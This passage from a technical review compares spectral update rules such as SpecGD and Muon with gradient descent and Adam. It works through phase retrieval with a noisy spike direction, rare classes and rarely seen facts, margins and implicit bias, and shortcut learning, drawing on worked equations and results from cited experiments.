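| Irrelevant direction (b) | 4(1 + s)(m + 2(1 + s)b − 1) |
| Everything else (c) | 4(m + 2c − 1) |

The updates for a are as follows, and those for b and c have the same form with their own g:

GD: a ← a(1 − ηg)²

SpecGD: √a ← |√a − η·sign(g)|

The gradient's singular values are the sizes of g times √a, √b and √c. The polar factor sets them all to one, which leaves only the sign of g. This is the fixed-size form of SpecGD.

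The input variance 1 + s multiplies g for the irrelevant direction, so it directly speeds up the growth of b under GD. Under SpecGD, it affects only the point at which b stops growing.

### Two stages of training

Near the start, a, b, c and m are all close to zero, and g is about −12 for the signal, −4(1 + s) for the irrelevant direction and −4 for the rest. All three values are negative, so all three coefficients grow. The coefficient for the irrelevant direction grows because the network's average output is too small, and larger weights in any direction raise that average, most of all along v, where the inputs are largest.

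Under GD, each early step multiplies a by about 1 + 24η, b by about 1 + 8η(1 + s) and c by about 1 + 8η. With s below 2, the signal grows fastest. With s = 50, the irrelevant direction grows at 17 times the signal's exponential rate and soon accounts for nearly all of the output. The first stage ends when b stops growing, which happens when m + 2(1 + s)b reaches 1. Since m is then almost entirely (1 + s)b, b ≈ 1/(3(1 + s)) at that point.

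In the second stage, the signal still has a negative g, so it keeps growing by a factor of about 1 + 21η per step. It starts this stage not much larger than at initialisation, so reaching a value near 1 takes a number of steps proportional to (log d)/η. As a approaches 1, b and c shrink.

SpecGD adds η to √a, √b and √c at every early step, so the three coefficients stay equal and the alignment stays at 1/√d. The first stage ends when each coefficient reaches about 1/(d + 3s + 2). After that, b and c can barely grow, because b is limited to roughly 1/(3(1 + s)) and c to roughly 1/d. The signal can grow until m + 2a = 3, so √a keeps rising by η per step and the alignment rises too.

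The signal therefore has no early advantage under SpecGD, and even loses the threefold advantage over the ordinary directions that it has under GD. It stands out from the other directions because its coefficient has a much higher limit. The limits are the same under GD, but there b reaches its limit long before a has grown much.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the two stages with d = 300, s = 10 and a learning rate of 0.001 for both rules. Iterating the equations with these settings, from an average output of 0.01, gives approximately these alignments:

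| Step | GD | SpecGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 0.080 | 0.058 |
| 90 | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

GD's alignment rises slightly at first, while the signal grows relative to the 298 ordinary directions and b is still small. It then falls to less than a quarter of its starting value as b comes to dominate, and recovers once b stops growing. SpecGD is far ahead at step 200, but GD overtakes it at around step 360 because GD's exponential growth eventually outpaces SpecGD's fixed increase in √a.

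According to the paper, SpecGD reaches high alignment in significantly fewer steps, but these numbers support that only for alignment up to about 0.9. The shared learning rate also puts SpecGD at a disadvantage, because √a needs nearly 1,000 steps to reach 1 at 0.001 per step, and the theory allows SpecGD a much larger rate.

SpecGD's loss also ended up much lower than GD's, even after both were almost perfectly aligned. The equations suggest that this is because, late in training, each GD step removes a fraction of c proportional to c, so c falls only in proportion to one over the number of steps. SpecGD subtracts a fixed amount from √c at each step, so it removes nearly all of c in a limited number of steps, after which √c stays within about η of zero.

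A stronger spike doesn't necessarily make GD's alignment fall further. Braun and colleagues prove that the alignment ends the first stage far below its starting value only when s is much smaller than √d. For larger s, b stops growing at such a low value that it hardly affects the alignment. With d = 10,000 and an initial average output of 1/log d, as in their proof, the equations give a fall from 0.01 to about 0.003 for s = 50, but only to about 0.0097 for s = 1,000. A very strong spike instead hinders GD by forcing it to use a smaller learning rate.

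### Steps at the permitted learning rates

The theorems cover spike strengths between roughly log d and d. They guarantee this behaviour at the following learning rates, where κ is a small constant:

| | GD | SpecGD |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | At most 1/(16(1 + s)) | κ/√(d + s) |
| First stage, in steps | Order log d | Order 1 |
| Second stage, in steps | Order (1 + s) log d | Order √(d + s) |

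The entries for GD assume the largest permitted learning rate. GD's first stage then takes about as long for a strong spike as for a weak one, because the faster growth of b offsets the smaller learning rate. For a given learning rate, the signal's growth barely depends on s, so the smaller learning rate required by a larger s makes the signal grow more slowly.

For d = 10,000, the second-stage expressions come to:

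| Spike strength s | GD: (1 + s) log d | SpecGD: √(d + s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9,220 | 105 |

The upper bounds on the two rules' step counts are about equal at s = 10 and differ roughly ninetyfold at s = 1,000. Because they are only upper bounds, with unknown constant factors, they don't show which rule is faster at s = 10 or that the real gap at s = 1,000 is ninetyfold. They also don't show that GD is slow, since it might finish in far fewer steps than its bound.

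The equations themselves fill some of these gaps. Under GD, a can never grow by more than a factor of (1 + 12η)² per step, which sets a minimum number of steps. Under SpecGD, the number of steps to a given a is simply the required change in √a divided by η. Taking κ = 0.1 as an example, and counting the steps until a = 0.1, we get:

| Spike strength s | GD | SpecGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 70 to 110 | About 310 |
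| 1,000 | About 6,000 to 10,000 | About 330 |

On this estimate, GD is about three times faster at s = 10, and SpecGD is 20 to 30 times faster at s = 1,000. A different κ would change both comparisons, but the bounds still show how the two rules scale. GD's step count rises in proportion to the spike strength, while SpecGD's hardly changes as long as s is well below d.

GD might also be able to use a larger learning rate than the theorem permits, but not much larger. At a perfect solution with a single active neuron, adding a small multiple ε of v to that neuron's weights raises the loss by about 4(1 + s)ε². The curvature in this direction is 8(1 + s), which for s above 2 is the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. The usual stability limit for GD's learning rate is 2 divided by the sharpness. Here that is 1/(4(1 + s)), four times the rate the theorem permits. Even if GD ran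 four times faster, it would still need at least 1,500 steps at s = 1,000.

### Experiments with random weights and minibatches

The experiments relax several of the theory's assumptions. In one, Braun and colleagues trained 100 neurons on 300-dimensional inputs, with small random Gaussian initial weights and batches of 5,000. They varied the learning rate and the spike strength over a grid and recorded the alignment after 1,000 steps. When the spike was strong, GD failed to align at moderately large learning rates. SpecGD aligned well across the grid, apparently even at learning rates above those in the theorem for SpecGD.

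Testing a range of learning rates makes this a fairer comparison than the run at 0.001. In the failed GD runs, b grew far beyond the level where it should have stopped, and at the highest rates the loss diverged. As in the CIFAR-10 sweep, part of SpecGD's advantage comes from its fixed step size. Giving GD a fixed step size would also prevent the runaway growth, but b would still outgrow a because each step would be divided between them in the same proportions as before.

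Another experiment replaced the single spike with a power law, making the variance along the i-th direction proportional to 1/i². For 300 inputs scaled to an average variance of 1, this gives variances from about 183 down to 0.002. The signal lay along one of the directions with the least variance. The three-number description no longer applies here. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) found that phase retrieval on power-law inputs leads to an infinite hierarchy of coupled equations, even for gradient descent on a single neuron.

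With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 500, the loss was erratic under both rules and showed no clear decrease over 1,000 steps. GD's alignment with the signal stayed near zero throughout, while SpecGD's fell at first and then rose well above GD's.

The settings help explain how alignment could improve without a clear fall in the loss. Because the inputs vary so little along the signal, w must have a length of about 20 to give an average target of 1. A thousand SpecGD steps of 0.001 can change W by at most 1 in spectral norm. SpecGD could therefore find the direction of the signal, but its weights along that direction could produce less than 1% of the required output. The experiment is good evidence about which directions each rule favours, but neither network learned the task.

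Braun and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the power-law exponent, and added Muon to the comparison. GD performed significantly worse as the variances became more uneven, while SpecGD and Muon were much more stable.

In the last test, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network had to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in real images from the MNIST data set. Each image was a list of 784 standardised pixel values, to which the researchers added a random multiple of one fixed unit vector. They chose a vector perpendicular to the difference between the average 4 and the average 9, and drew the multiples independently of the labels, with a standard deviation of 200. A standardised image has a typical length of at most about 28, so the added noise was usually several times as long as the image.

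With full-batch training, GD had trouble separating the digits, while SpecGD and Muon were much more stable and behaved similarly to each other. So the effect doesn't depend on squared activations or on an exact polar factor. However, the perturbation's variance of 40,000 is about 50 times the number of inputs, which is well outside the range of the theorems.

### When the irrelevant direction mixes with the signal

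None of these experiments tests the assumption that the irrelevant direction is perpendicular to the signal. The theory depends on this assumption and the symmetrical start to make w and v separate singular directions of the gradient. The polar factor can give each its own step of size η only if they are separate.

Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, analyse a linear regression problem in which the inputs have curvature k in one strong direction and 1 in all others. One component of the error has size α along the strong direction and β along an ordinary one. In the gradient, these become kα and β, but they still belong to a single singular direction, so taking the polar factor rescales them together and leaves their ratio unchanged. With k = 1,000 and α = β, the step is 1,000 times as long along the strong direction as along the ordinary one.

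The bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to k for exact SpecGD, as it does for GD. The actual number of steps also grows with k. With a large constant learning rate, α overshoots zero and keeps bouncing, while β shrinks by only about a fraction 2/k per step. A learning rate small enough to avoid the bouncing needs on the order of k steps to remove β.

Du and Su remove the dependence on k by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' second-moment matrix before taking the polar factor, which undoes the stretching that the inputs cause. With this correction added to Muon, a 124-million-parameter language model reached Muon's final loss in 6% fewer steps. The model's layer inputs were highly uneven, so Muon evidently does not fully solve the problem, but the correction brought only a modest gain.

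Linear regression with random errors in every direction gives an intermediate result. *Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) shows that large-batch Muon corrects for the square root of the unevenness in the input variances. The paper compares Muon with sign descent, which makes no such correction for general inputs, but not with GD. It also finds that with small batches, Muon makes the correction in only some directions. This limit does not appear in the phase retrieval theory, which uses the population loss and so in effect assumes an infinitely large batch.

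High variance can also be useful. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies targets that depend on a single direction of the input. When the inputs vary most along that direction, a network can learn from fewer examples, although a common form of gradient training can still miss the signal unless it normalises the weights appropriately. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) varies the angle between the two directions in linear networks trained with GD, with the perpendicular case at one end of the range. At the other end, where v and w coincide, GD's preference for high-variance directions would speed up the signal's early growth, and SpecGD would lose that advantage.

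GD also has difficulty with uneven inputs outside phase retrieval. In *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025) prove that SGD learns poor features in two other models when the input variances differ. In one of them, a two-layer linear network, even mild differences can slow SGD drastically. They address this with a form of K-FAC, which uses the inverse of the input covariance, as Du and Su's correction does. Scaling each weight separately, as Adam does, helped only a little.

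Equal growth has other effects when the extra direction is not pure noise. In linear classifiers, it lets SpecGD learn the components of rare and common classes at the same rate. However, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a Muon-trained network relied more on a shortcut feature in the images than an SGD-trained one did.

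## Rare classes and rarely seen facts

Rare patterns in the data can produce weak directions in the gradient. The gradient averages over training examples, so a class that makes up 1% of them gets only about 1% of the weight, however badly the network handles it. If the class has its own input and output directions, it adds a small singular value to the gradient, so GD learns it slowly.

### A linear classifier with unequal classes

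Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, work this out for a linear classifier. Class c makes up a fraction p of the data. Its inputs scatter around a mean vector of length μ with variance σ² in every direction, and the mean vectors of different classes are perpendicular. For an input x, the classifier outputs the vector Wx, which has one entry per class. Training minimizes the squared error between these entries and targets of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

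Starting from W = 0, each class keeps its own singular direction throughout training, so a single weight w describes what W has learned about it. The gradient's first singular value for the class is μp. Let h = μ²p + σ², the mean square of the inputs along the class's mean vector. The best value of w is w* = μp/h, and after t steps

GD: w = w*(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ)

SpecGD: w = ηt, until it reaches w*

The class means are also the leading principal components of the inputs, the directions in which the inputs are largest. GD approaches its target faster along the dominant components, whereas fixed-size SpecGD learns all of them at the same rate. (The formula leaves out the usual bouncing around the target.)

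Take two classes with 90% and 10% of the data, μ = 1, σ² = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| First singular value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean square h | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Target w* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GD steps to within 5% of the target | About 300 | About 1,500 |
| SpecGD steps to the target | 90 | 50 |

SpecGD fits the rare class first because that class's w has a lower target. Raising the w of any class adds the same noise to every example's output but improves only that class's examples. A rare class has fewer examples to improve, so raising its w stops reducing the overall loss at a lower value.

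The step counts are a poor measure of overall speed because η = 0.01 is far too small for GD. At its best constant learning rate, about 1.67, GD gets both classes within 5% in eight steps. With rarer classes and less noise, the values of h differ by much more than a factor of five, and no single learning rate works well for all of them.

Both rules end at the same weights, so SpecGD's benefit appears only during training. After 50 steps, the loss on rare-class examples is 0.46 under GD and 0.15 under SpecGD. The SpecGD loss then rises to 0.18 because the weight of the common class is still growing and adds noise. The GD loss eventually reaches 0.18 too. Stopping early therefore helps the rare class under SpecGD.

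Step length doesn't explain the difference. Normalised GD, which divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm, follows the same path as GD when the steps are small. When the common class's weight reaches 0.5, the rare class's weight is 0.075 under both methods, compared with 0.5 under SpecGD. The CIFAR-10 learning-rate sweep lacks this control. Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that if the rarest class is rare enough, normalised GD's loss on that class exceeds SpecGD's by an amount that grows at least in proportion to time until SpecGD has fitted the class.

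GD learns common classes faster only when the noise is fairly weak. If σ² is much larger than μ²p for every class, all the values of h are close to σ², and GD approaches every target at nearly the same rate. A second linear layer removes this exception, because GD's learning time from a small starting point is then roughly proportional to 1/p. In the example, the rare class therefore takes nine times as long as the common one. The second layer has the opposite effect on SpecGD, shrinking the gap between the two classes' finishing times from 80% to 34%.

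### Rare classes in images and text

On real images, Vasudeva and colleagues compared Muon with two other rules whose steps have a fixed size: normalised GD with momentum, and Signum, which steps along the signs of the momentum. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images for each of five classes and 250 for each of the other five. After one pass through the data, Muon had about 20% accuracy on the rare classes, while the other two had less than 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. With equal class sizes, all three performed similarly. On CIFAR-100 the degree of imbalance mattered less, though Muon was at least as good as the others throughout.

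According to the paper's appendix, Muon used one Newton–Schulz iteration per step. If that means the polynomial was applied only once, each step shrinks the gap between a strong and a weak direction by at most a factor of five, so the result may not depend on a nearly exact polar factor.

Adam is much harder to beat than SGD on rare data. In a small transformer trained on 500 children's stories, Muon learned both rare and frequent tokens faster than Adam or SGD. But when a pretrained ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on the imbalanced CIFAR-10 set, Adam did best on the rare classes, followed by Muon and Signum. On MultiNLI (relations between sentences) and CelebA (hair colour in photographs), Muon beat SGD on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy, but Adam was slightly ahead of Muon on MultiNLI and about level with it on CelebA.

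Giving rare classes more weight in the loss had a stronger balancing effect than switching to Muon. However, this weighting requires knowing which examples are rare, while using Muon does not.

### A matrix that stores facts

The training text of language models has the same imbalance, with a few facts appearing constantly and most hardly at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, study this imbalance with a linear associative memory, a single matrix W that maps questions to answers. Each question is a unit vector e, and its answer is a unit vector a. Adding the outer product aeᵀ to W stores the pair. If the question vectors are perpendicular, multiplying W by e returns exactly a. The model converts the match between the product of W and e and each possible answer into probabilities.

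At W = 0, the gradient is close to minus the sum of these outer products, each multiplied by the frequency p of its question. The gradient's singular values are therefore roughly these frequencies.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 facts account for 80% of the questions, so that each of these common facts comes up 16 times as often as a rare one. One GD step long enough to give the common answers 90% probability raises the rare answers to only 0.18%, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. One SpecGD step of suitable length gives common and rare answers alike about 90%. Wang and colleagues prove that this balance holds for any perpendicular unit vectors and persists over many steps.

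In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) track the loss under both rules over a whole run. Under GD, the loss on a fact falls as 1/(pt), where p is the fact's frequency and t is training time, so a fact that is 16 times rarer takes 16 times as long to reach the same loss. Under SpecGD, the loss falls roughly as e⁻ᵗ for every fact. The difference comes from how each rule changes m, the right answer's lead in score over the wrong ones, since the loss is roughly e⁻ᵐ. GD increases m at a rate of about pe⁻ᵐ, which slows as the fact is learned and gives e⁻ᵐ ≈ 1/(pt). SpecGD adds about the same amount to m at every step.

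Some of this speed-up comes from the fixed step size. By the same calculation, losses under normalised GD with small steps also eventually fall exponentially, but a fact 16 times rarer would still have a loss 16 times higher. Equalising the singular values removes this gap between rare and common facts.

SpecGD still has an advantage over GD when some of the training answers are wrong. Li and colleagues split the facts into groups whose frequencies follow a power law. If the i-th group's frequency is proportional to 1/i², GD's excess loss after T steps cannot fall faster than about 1/√T, while SpecGD's can fall as fast as about 1/T² if the learning rate is chosen to suit the length of the run.

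A memory of width d can store at most d facts if its vectors are perpendicular, far fewer than a d × d matrix can hold. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random vectors that overlap, and a slightly softened polar factor. If d = 1,000 and the i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, one SpecGD step stores about 10,000 facts and one SGD step about 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

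This lead depends on large batches, since neither rule can learn facts that the batch does not contain. It also shrinks over time. Kim and colleagues find that, in a simplified model of later steps, SGD takes about three steps to store d facts, and both rules then approach the limit of roughly d² facts at the same pace.

### Rare facts in a trained transformer

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a real network by training a 160-million-parameter transformer to answer questions about invented people, such as where someone was born or studied. The most common of the 32,768 classes had 196,608 training examples, while the 16,384 rarest had six each. They scored models by whether the first token of each answer was right.

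SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon all quickly reached nearly perfect performance on the most common classes. On rare classes, SGD did poorly, Adam did clearly better, and Muon did substantially better than Adam, with less variation between runs.

The same researchers examined the singular values of the weights in models trained on ordinary web text. Muon's weight matrices had flatter spectra than Adam's from early in training, and their spectra hardly changed with the random starting point, whereas Adam's did. The researchers take this as a sign that Muon stores frequent and infrequent knowledge with similar strength. This evidence is rather indirect and less convincing than the accuracy on rare facts, because adding up steps with nearly equal singular values tends to produce weights with flat spectra whatever the network has learned.

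### Which matrices benefit

If Muon helps by storing facts more evenly, it should help most when applied to the matrices that store them. Earlier research found that facts are stored mainly in the MLP matrices and the attention value and output matrices. The query and key matrices instead determine which tokens attend to which.

Wang and colleagues therefore applied Muon to some matrices of the 160-million-parameter model and Adam to the rest. They tested this with an ordinary MLP, which has an input and an output matrix, and with a gated one, which adds a gate matrix. The table gives the validation loss after 10,000 steps.

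| Matrices trained with Muon | Non-gated MLP | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| MLP input | 3.717 | 3.792 |
| MLP output | 3.702 | 3.784 |
| MLP gate | – | 3.785 |
| Value, output and whole MLP | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All of these | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Using Muon on the value, output and MLP matrices gives about 95% of the full improvement over Adam in both models. Using it on the query and key matrices alone gives about 9% of it, although they have as many parameters as the value and output matrices. The pattern was the same in a 700-million-parameter model.

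Gating changes which MLP matrix matters most. Wang and colleagues emphasise the output matrix, and their results without gating support this. Starting from the second-to-last row, returning the output matrix to Adam raises the loss by 0.092, compared with 0.020 for the input matrix. In the gated model, returning the input matrix to Adam raises the loss most, by 0.052, compared with 0.037 for the output matrix and 0.017 for the gate. Gating did not reduce Muon's total gain over Adam, even though GD had done better than SpecGD with random SwiGLU features in the single-layer test.

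The ablation compares Muon only with Adam, so it doesn't show which matrices would gain most from using Muon instead of SGD. All the mixtures also used the learning rate chosen for full Muon, which may have disadvantaged some of them.

Results are less clear-cut in other architectures. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* includes a similar ablation in a small model whose MLPs are split into experts. With AdamW on everything except the router, which assigns tokens to experts, the loss was 3.248. Switching only the experts to Muon lowered it to 3.205, switching only attention lowered it to 3.220, and full Muon lowered it to 3.175. The experts benefited more, but attention accounted for a good share of the improvement.

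A flatter spectrum is evidently not enough by itself to improve a layer. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) tests Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The gain came from applying Muon to the output projection. Applying it to the input projections made their spectra much flatter but did not lower the loss. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds the sharpest difference between Muon's and AdamW's gradient spectra in the query, key and value matrices, but two of these gained little from Muon in the language model.

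### How much sign-based rules help

Adam already does much better than SGD on rare classes, so part of Muon's advantage over SGD might not need a spectral rule. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, compare the two kinds of rule on examples from a rare group that nobody has labelled as such. They write ψ for the largest influence the group can have on the gradient, which is roughly proportional to the group's share of the data. They bound how long training favours the majority, and the bound holds for any hidden group.

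The bound grows as 1/ψ² for GD but as 1/ψ for sign descent and SpecGD. If the group's influence is ten times weaker, the bound becomes 100 times larger for GD and ten times larger for the other two. But the theorem behind the milder bound covers any rule with normalised steps, including normalised GD. The bounds for these rules differ only through the average Frobenius length of their steps, so in this theory the advantage comes from the fixed step size, with no separate benefit from equal singular values.

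Muon and Adam behaved differently in the experiments. Lezane and colleagues made cars a rare class in CIFAR-10 and switched off momentum, which makes AdamW close to sign descent. They averaged accuracy over the first 30 iterations.

| Rule | Rare class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.04% | 92.92% |
| AdamW | 91.82% | 95.45% |
| Muon | 96.48% | 98.39% |

On the rare class, cars, AdamW's accuracy is a little over halfway from SGD's to Muon's. Muon also leads on the other classes, so some of its lead on cars reflects faster training. Accuracy on both groups later reached 99%. Each rule ran at one learning rate, so tuning could change the margins.

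On a forest-cover data set where a hidden class made up 1.6% of the examples, AdamW averaged 63.93% accuracy on that class and SGD averaged 51.40%. The gap on the remaining examples was under three points. The test did not include Muon. In a small GPT-2 model, the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens kept rising under SGD, while under AdamW and Muon it rose briefly and then fell. After 2,000 steps, Muon did better on these tokens than a fully trained reference model, but worse on the common tokens.

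Whether a sign-based rule balances rare and common facts depends on how the network represents them. In the associative memory, sign descent is as balanced as SpecGD when each fact uses its own coordinates, but Wang and colleagues find it nearly as uneven as GD for some overlapping representations. Li and colleagues show that sign descent could match SpecGD if it took signs in coordinates aligned with the directions of the facts, but in a real network those directions are not known in advance. Sign descent had the same weakness on the Zipf quadratic.

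Uneven data may also widen Muon's lead over Adam by increasing curvature more under Adam. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) trains both on synthetic text with increasingly unequal token frequencies. From the most even text to the most uneven, a normalised measure of sharpness rose from 1.63 to 2.38 under Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 under Muon.

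## Simple solutions, shortcuts and overfitting

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these solutions fail on new data. All of them have equally low training loss, so the update rule and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Researchers call a rule's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias.

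### Two kinds of margin

The clearest results are for linear classifiers on separable data, which some weight matrix classifies without error. Doubling such a matrix lowers the usual losses further, so the weights grow without bound and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. Only the direction of the weights, meaning the proportions between their entries, converges.

The margin is the smallest amount by which the right class outscores a wrong one across all training examples. It doubles when the weights double, so to compare margins fairly we divide by a norm of the weight matrix, and the result depends on which norm we use. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that GD tends to the direction with the largest margin per unit of Frobenius norm. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that fixed-size SpecGD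 with a decaying learning rate attains the largest margin per unit of spectral norm.

After t steps, the gap between SpecGD's margin and its best possible value is of order 1/√t, up to a logarithmic factor, while the gap for GD is of order 1/log t. Normalised GD approaches its own best margin at least as fast as SpecGD does, so most of this speedup comes from the fixed step size.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. The only training input is the matrix diag(2, 1), with a positive label, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries of the weights and the input. Each rule's direction, scaled to give a score of exactly 1, is as follows:

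| Rule | Weights | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | diag(0.4, 0.2) | 0.447 | 0.4 |
| SpecGD | diag(1/3, 1/3) | 0.471 | 0.333 |

Each solution is the smallest possible in its own norm. The weights start at zero, and every GD step is a multiple of diag(2, 1) while every SpecGD step is a multiple of diag(1, 1), so the weights under each rule stay multiples of the same matrix. For the new input diag(1, −1.5), GD's weights give a score of 0.1 and SpecGD's give −0.17. The two classifiers therefore classify this input differently, and the training data give no reason to prefer either.

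Muon's approximations change the result. With five Newton–Schulz rounds and no offset added to the Frobenius norm, the weak direction in this example gets about 1.6 times the weight of the strong one, which matches neither solution. Wu and colleagues prove that with any positive offset, such as the usual 10⁻⁷, Muon eventually reaches GD's margin if the learning rate is small enough. This happens because, as on quadratic losses, Muon's step becomes a GD step when gradients are tiny. A network whose loss stays well above zero may never reach that stage.

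### What weight decay adds

Weight decay gives Muon a spectral preference that does not depend on separable data. Each step replaces W by (1 − ηλ)W − ηO, where O has spectral norm at most 1. If W has spectral norm at most 1/λ, the new weights have spectral norm at most

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

If W starts above this limit, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, or a little more in practice because Newton–Schulz can push the update's singular values above 1.

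Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with an exact polar factor converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under this limit. The proof requires suitably decreasing learning rates and some technical conditions. In the example above, the constrained minimum for λ = 0.1 is diag(10, 10), which has the same direction as the spectral margin solution. Weight decay is necessary for the limit, and *Muown* (2026) notes that the spectral norms of the weights drift upwards without it.

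A spectral limit restricts only the largest singular value, so it still allows complicated solutions. Measurements of trained weights are consistent with this. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an average stable rank of 114.72 in GPT-2 models trained with Muon and 65.75 in those trained with AdamW. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also found higher stable ranks under Muon, in the query, key and value matrices of another language model. Neither comparison includes GD.

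### One component at a time, or all together

Margins describe where training ends, but the rules also take different paths. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath compare these paths in a two-layer linear network, building on earlier work that includes the analysis by Vasudeva and colleagues. The inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, and the weights start close to zero. The relation between inputs and outputs then splits into separate components. If a component has true strength s, the strength σ that the network has learned by time t follows

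GD: dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

SpecGD: σ = t², until it reaches s

Under GD, each layer's gradient has the other layer's weights as a factor, so a component grows slowly while both are small. It grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so the time to learn it is roughly proportional to 1/s. SpecGD increases the component's singular value in each layer at a constant rate, so the product of the two singular values grows as t² and reaches s at time √s.

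Take two components with strengths 4 and 1, and let GD start with σ = 0.0001 for both:

| Time | GD, strong | GD, weak | SpecGD, strong | SpecGD, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 4 | 1 |

The time scales depend on the learning rates, so the table compares the order of learning, not the speed. At time 2, GD has a rank-one solution that contains only the strong component. Its loss then plateaus near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss can still fall. Passing through simpler solutions first is a form of simplicity bias. SpecGD does not plateau and never has the one-component solution.

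Both rules end with strengths 4 and 1, so in this model the order of learning matters only if training stops early. Lasting harm is possible only if the data allow several solutions.

Something similar happens with attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that in a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax function, GD learns one head at a time while SpecGD learns all of them together. In a simulation with 20 heads, GD activated only as many as the task required, and SpecGD activated all 20.

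### Three tasks where the order matters

Dragutinović and colleagues built tasks with more than one solution to test whether losing this order does harm. In one, they added a bright pixel to every handwritten digit in the MNIST training set, at a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify each image by either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They trained a small convolutional network for ten passes over the data, tuning the learning rate for each rule.

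When the pixel in the training images was fairly dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. This fits the theory, because SGD concentrates on the strongest feature, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. The same crossover appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

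Peak accuracy is a generous measure because finding the peak requires test images without the shortcut. But the final networks also differed. When the researchers moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the SGD network predicted the handwritten digit more often than the digit indicated by the pixel, and the Muon network did the reverse. Both networks still contained enough information to recover either feature, so they differed in which one they relied on.

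In another task, a linear network had seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into a fixed vector. Every source and destination had its own layer, and all shared a 64 × 64 hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

SGD and SpecGD both fitted the 14 pairings perfectly. SGD's network also gave the right answers on the other 35, while SpecGD's generally did not. SGD's hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, the rank of the underlying task, and SpecGD's had a much higher effective rank. Under GD, a component that serves many pairings receives gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than one that serves a single pairing. SpecGD removes this advantage by using the gradient's polar factor for its update.

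In the last task, a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer had to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in steps of constant size. With a step of 2, for example, a sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used a step of −2. The network trained with SGD predicted the test sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. Adam and AdamW also failed, and more weight decay did not help Muon.

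SGD still succeeded on the circle task with a different held-out step and with three or four heads. It failed with cross-entropy in place of squared error, with layer normalisation, with MLPs, and when the rank of each head was reduced from 12 to 8 or 4. Ordinary language models use cross-entropy, normalisation and MLPs, so the circle task is weak evidence about them. The pairing task has a clearer mechanism, but its network is linear.

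### Memorising wrong labels

The bright pixel was a shortcut shared by all images of a digit. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, study shortcuts that belong to a single training example and let a classifier memorise its label, even a wrong one. Each input is a matrix

X = yS + λuvᵀ

Here y is the true label, 1 or −1, and S is a signal shared by all examples. The unit vectors u and v form the example's own shortcut, and λ is the shortcut's strength. The signal and the shortcut lie in perpendicular directions. A fraction ρ of the n training labels are wrong. The vectors u are random in a space of dimension D, much larger than n, so a linear classifier can fit any labels. A new input has a new shortcut, so what the classifier memorised adds only noise to the new input's score.

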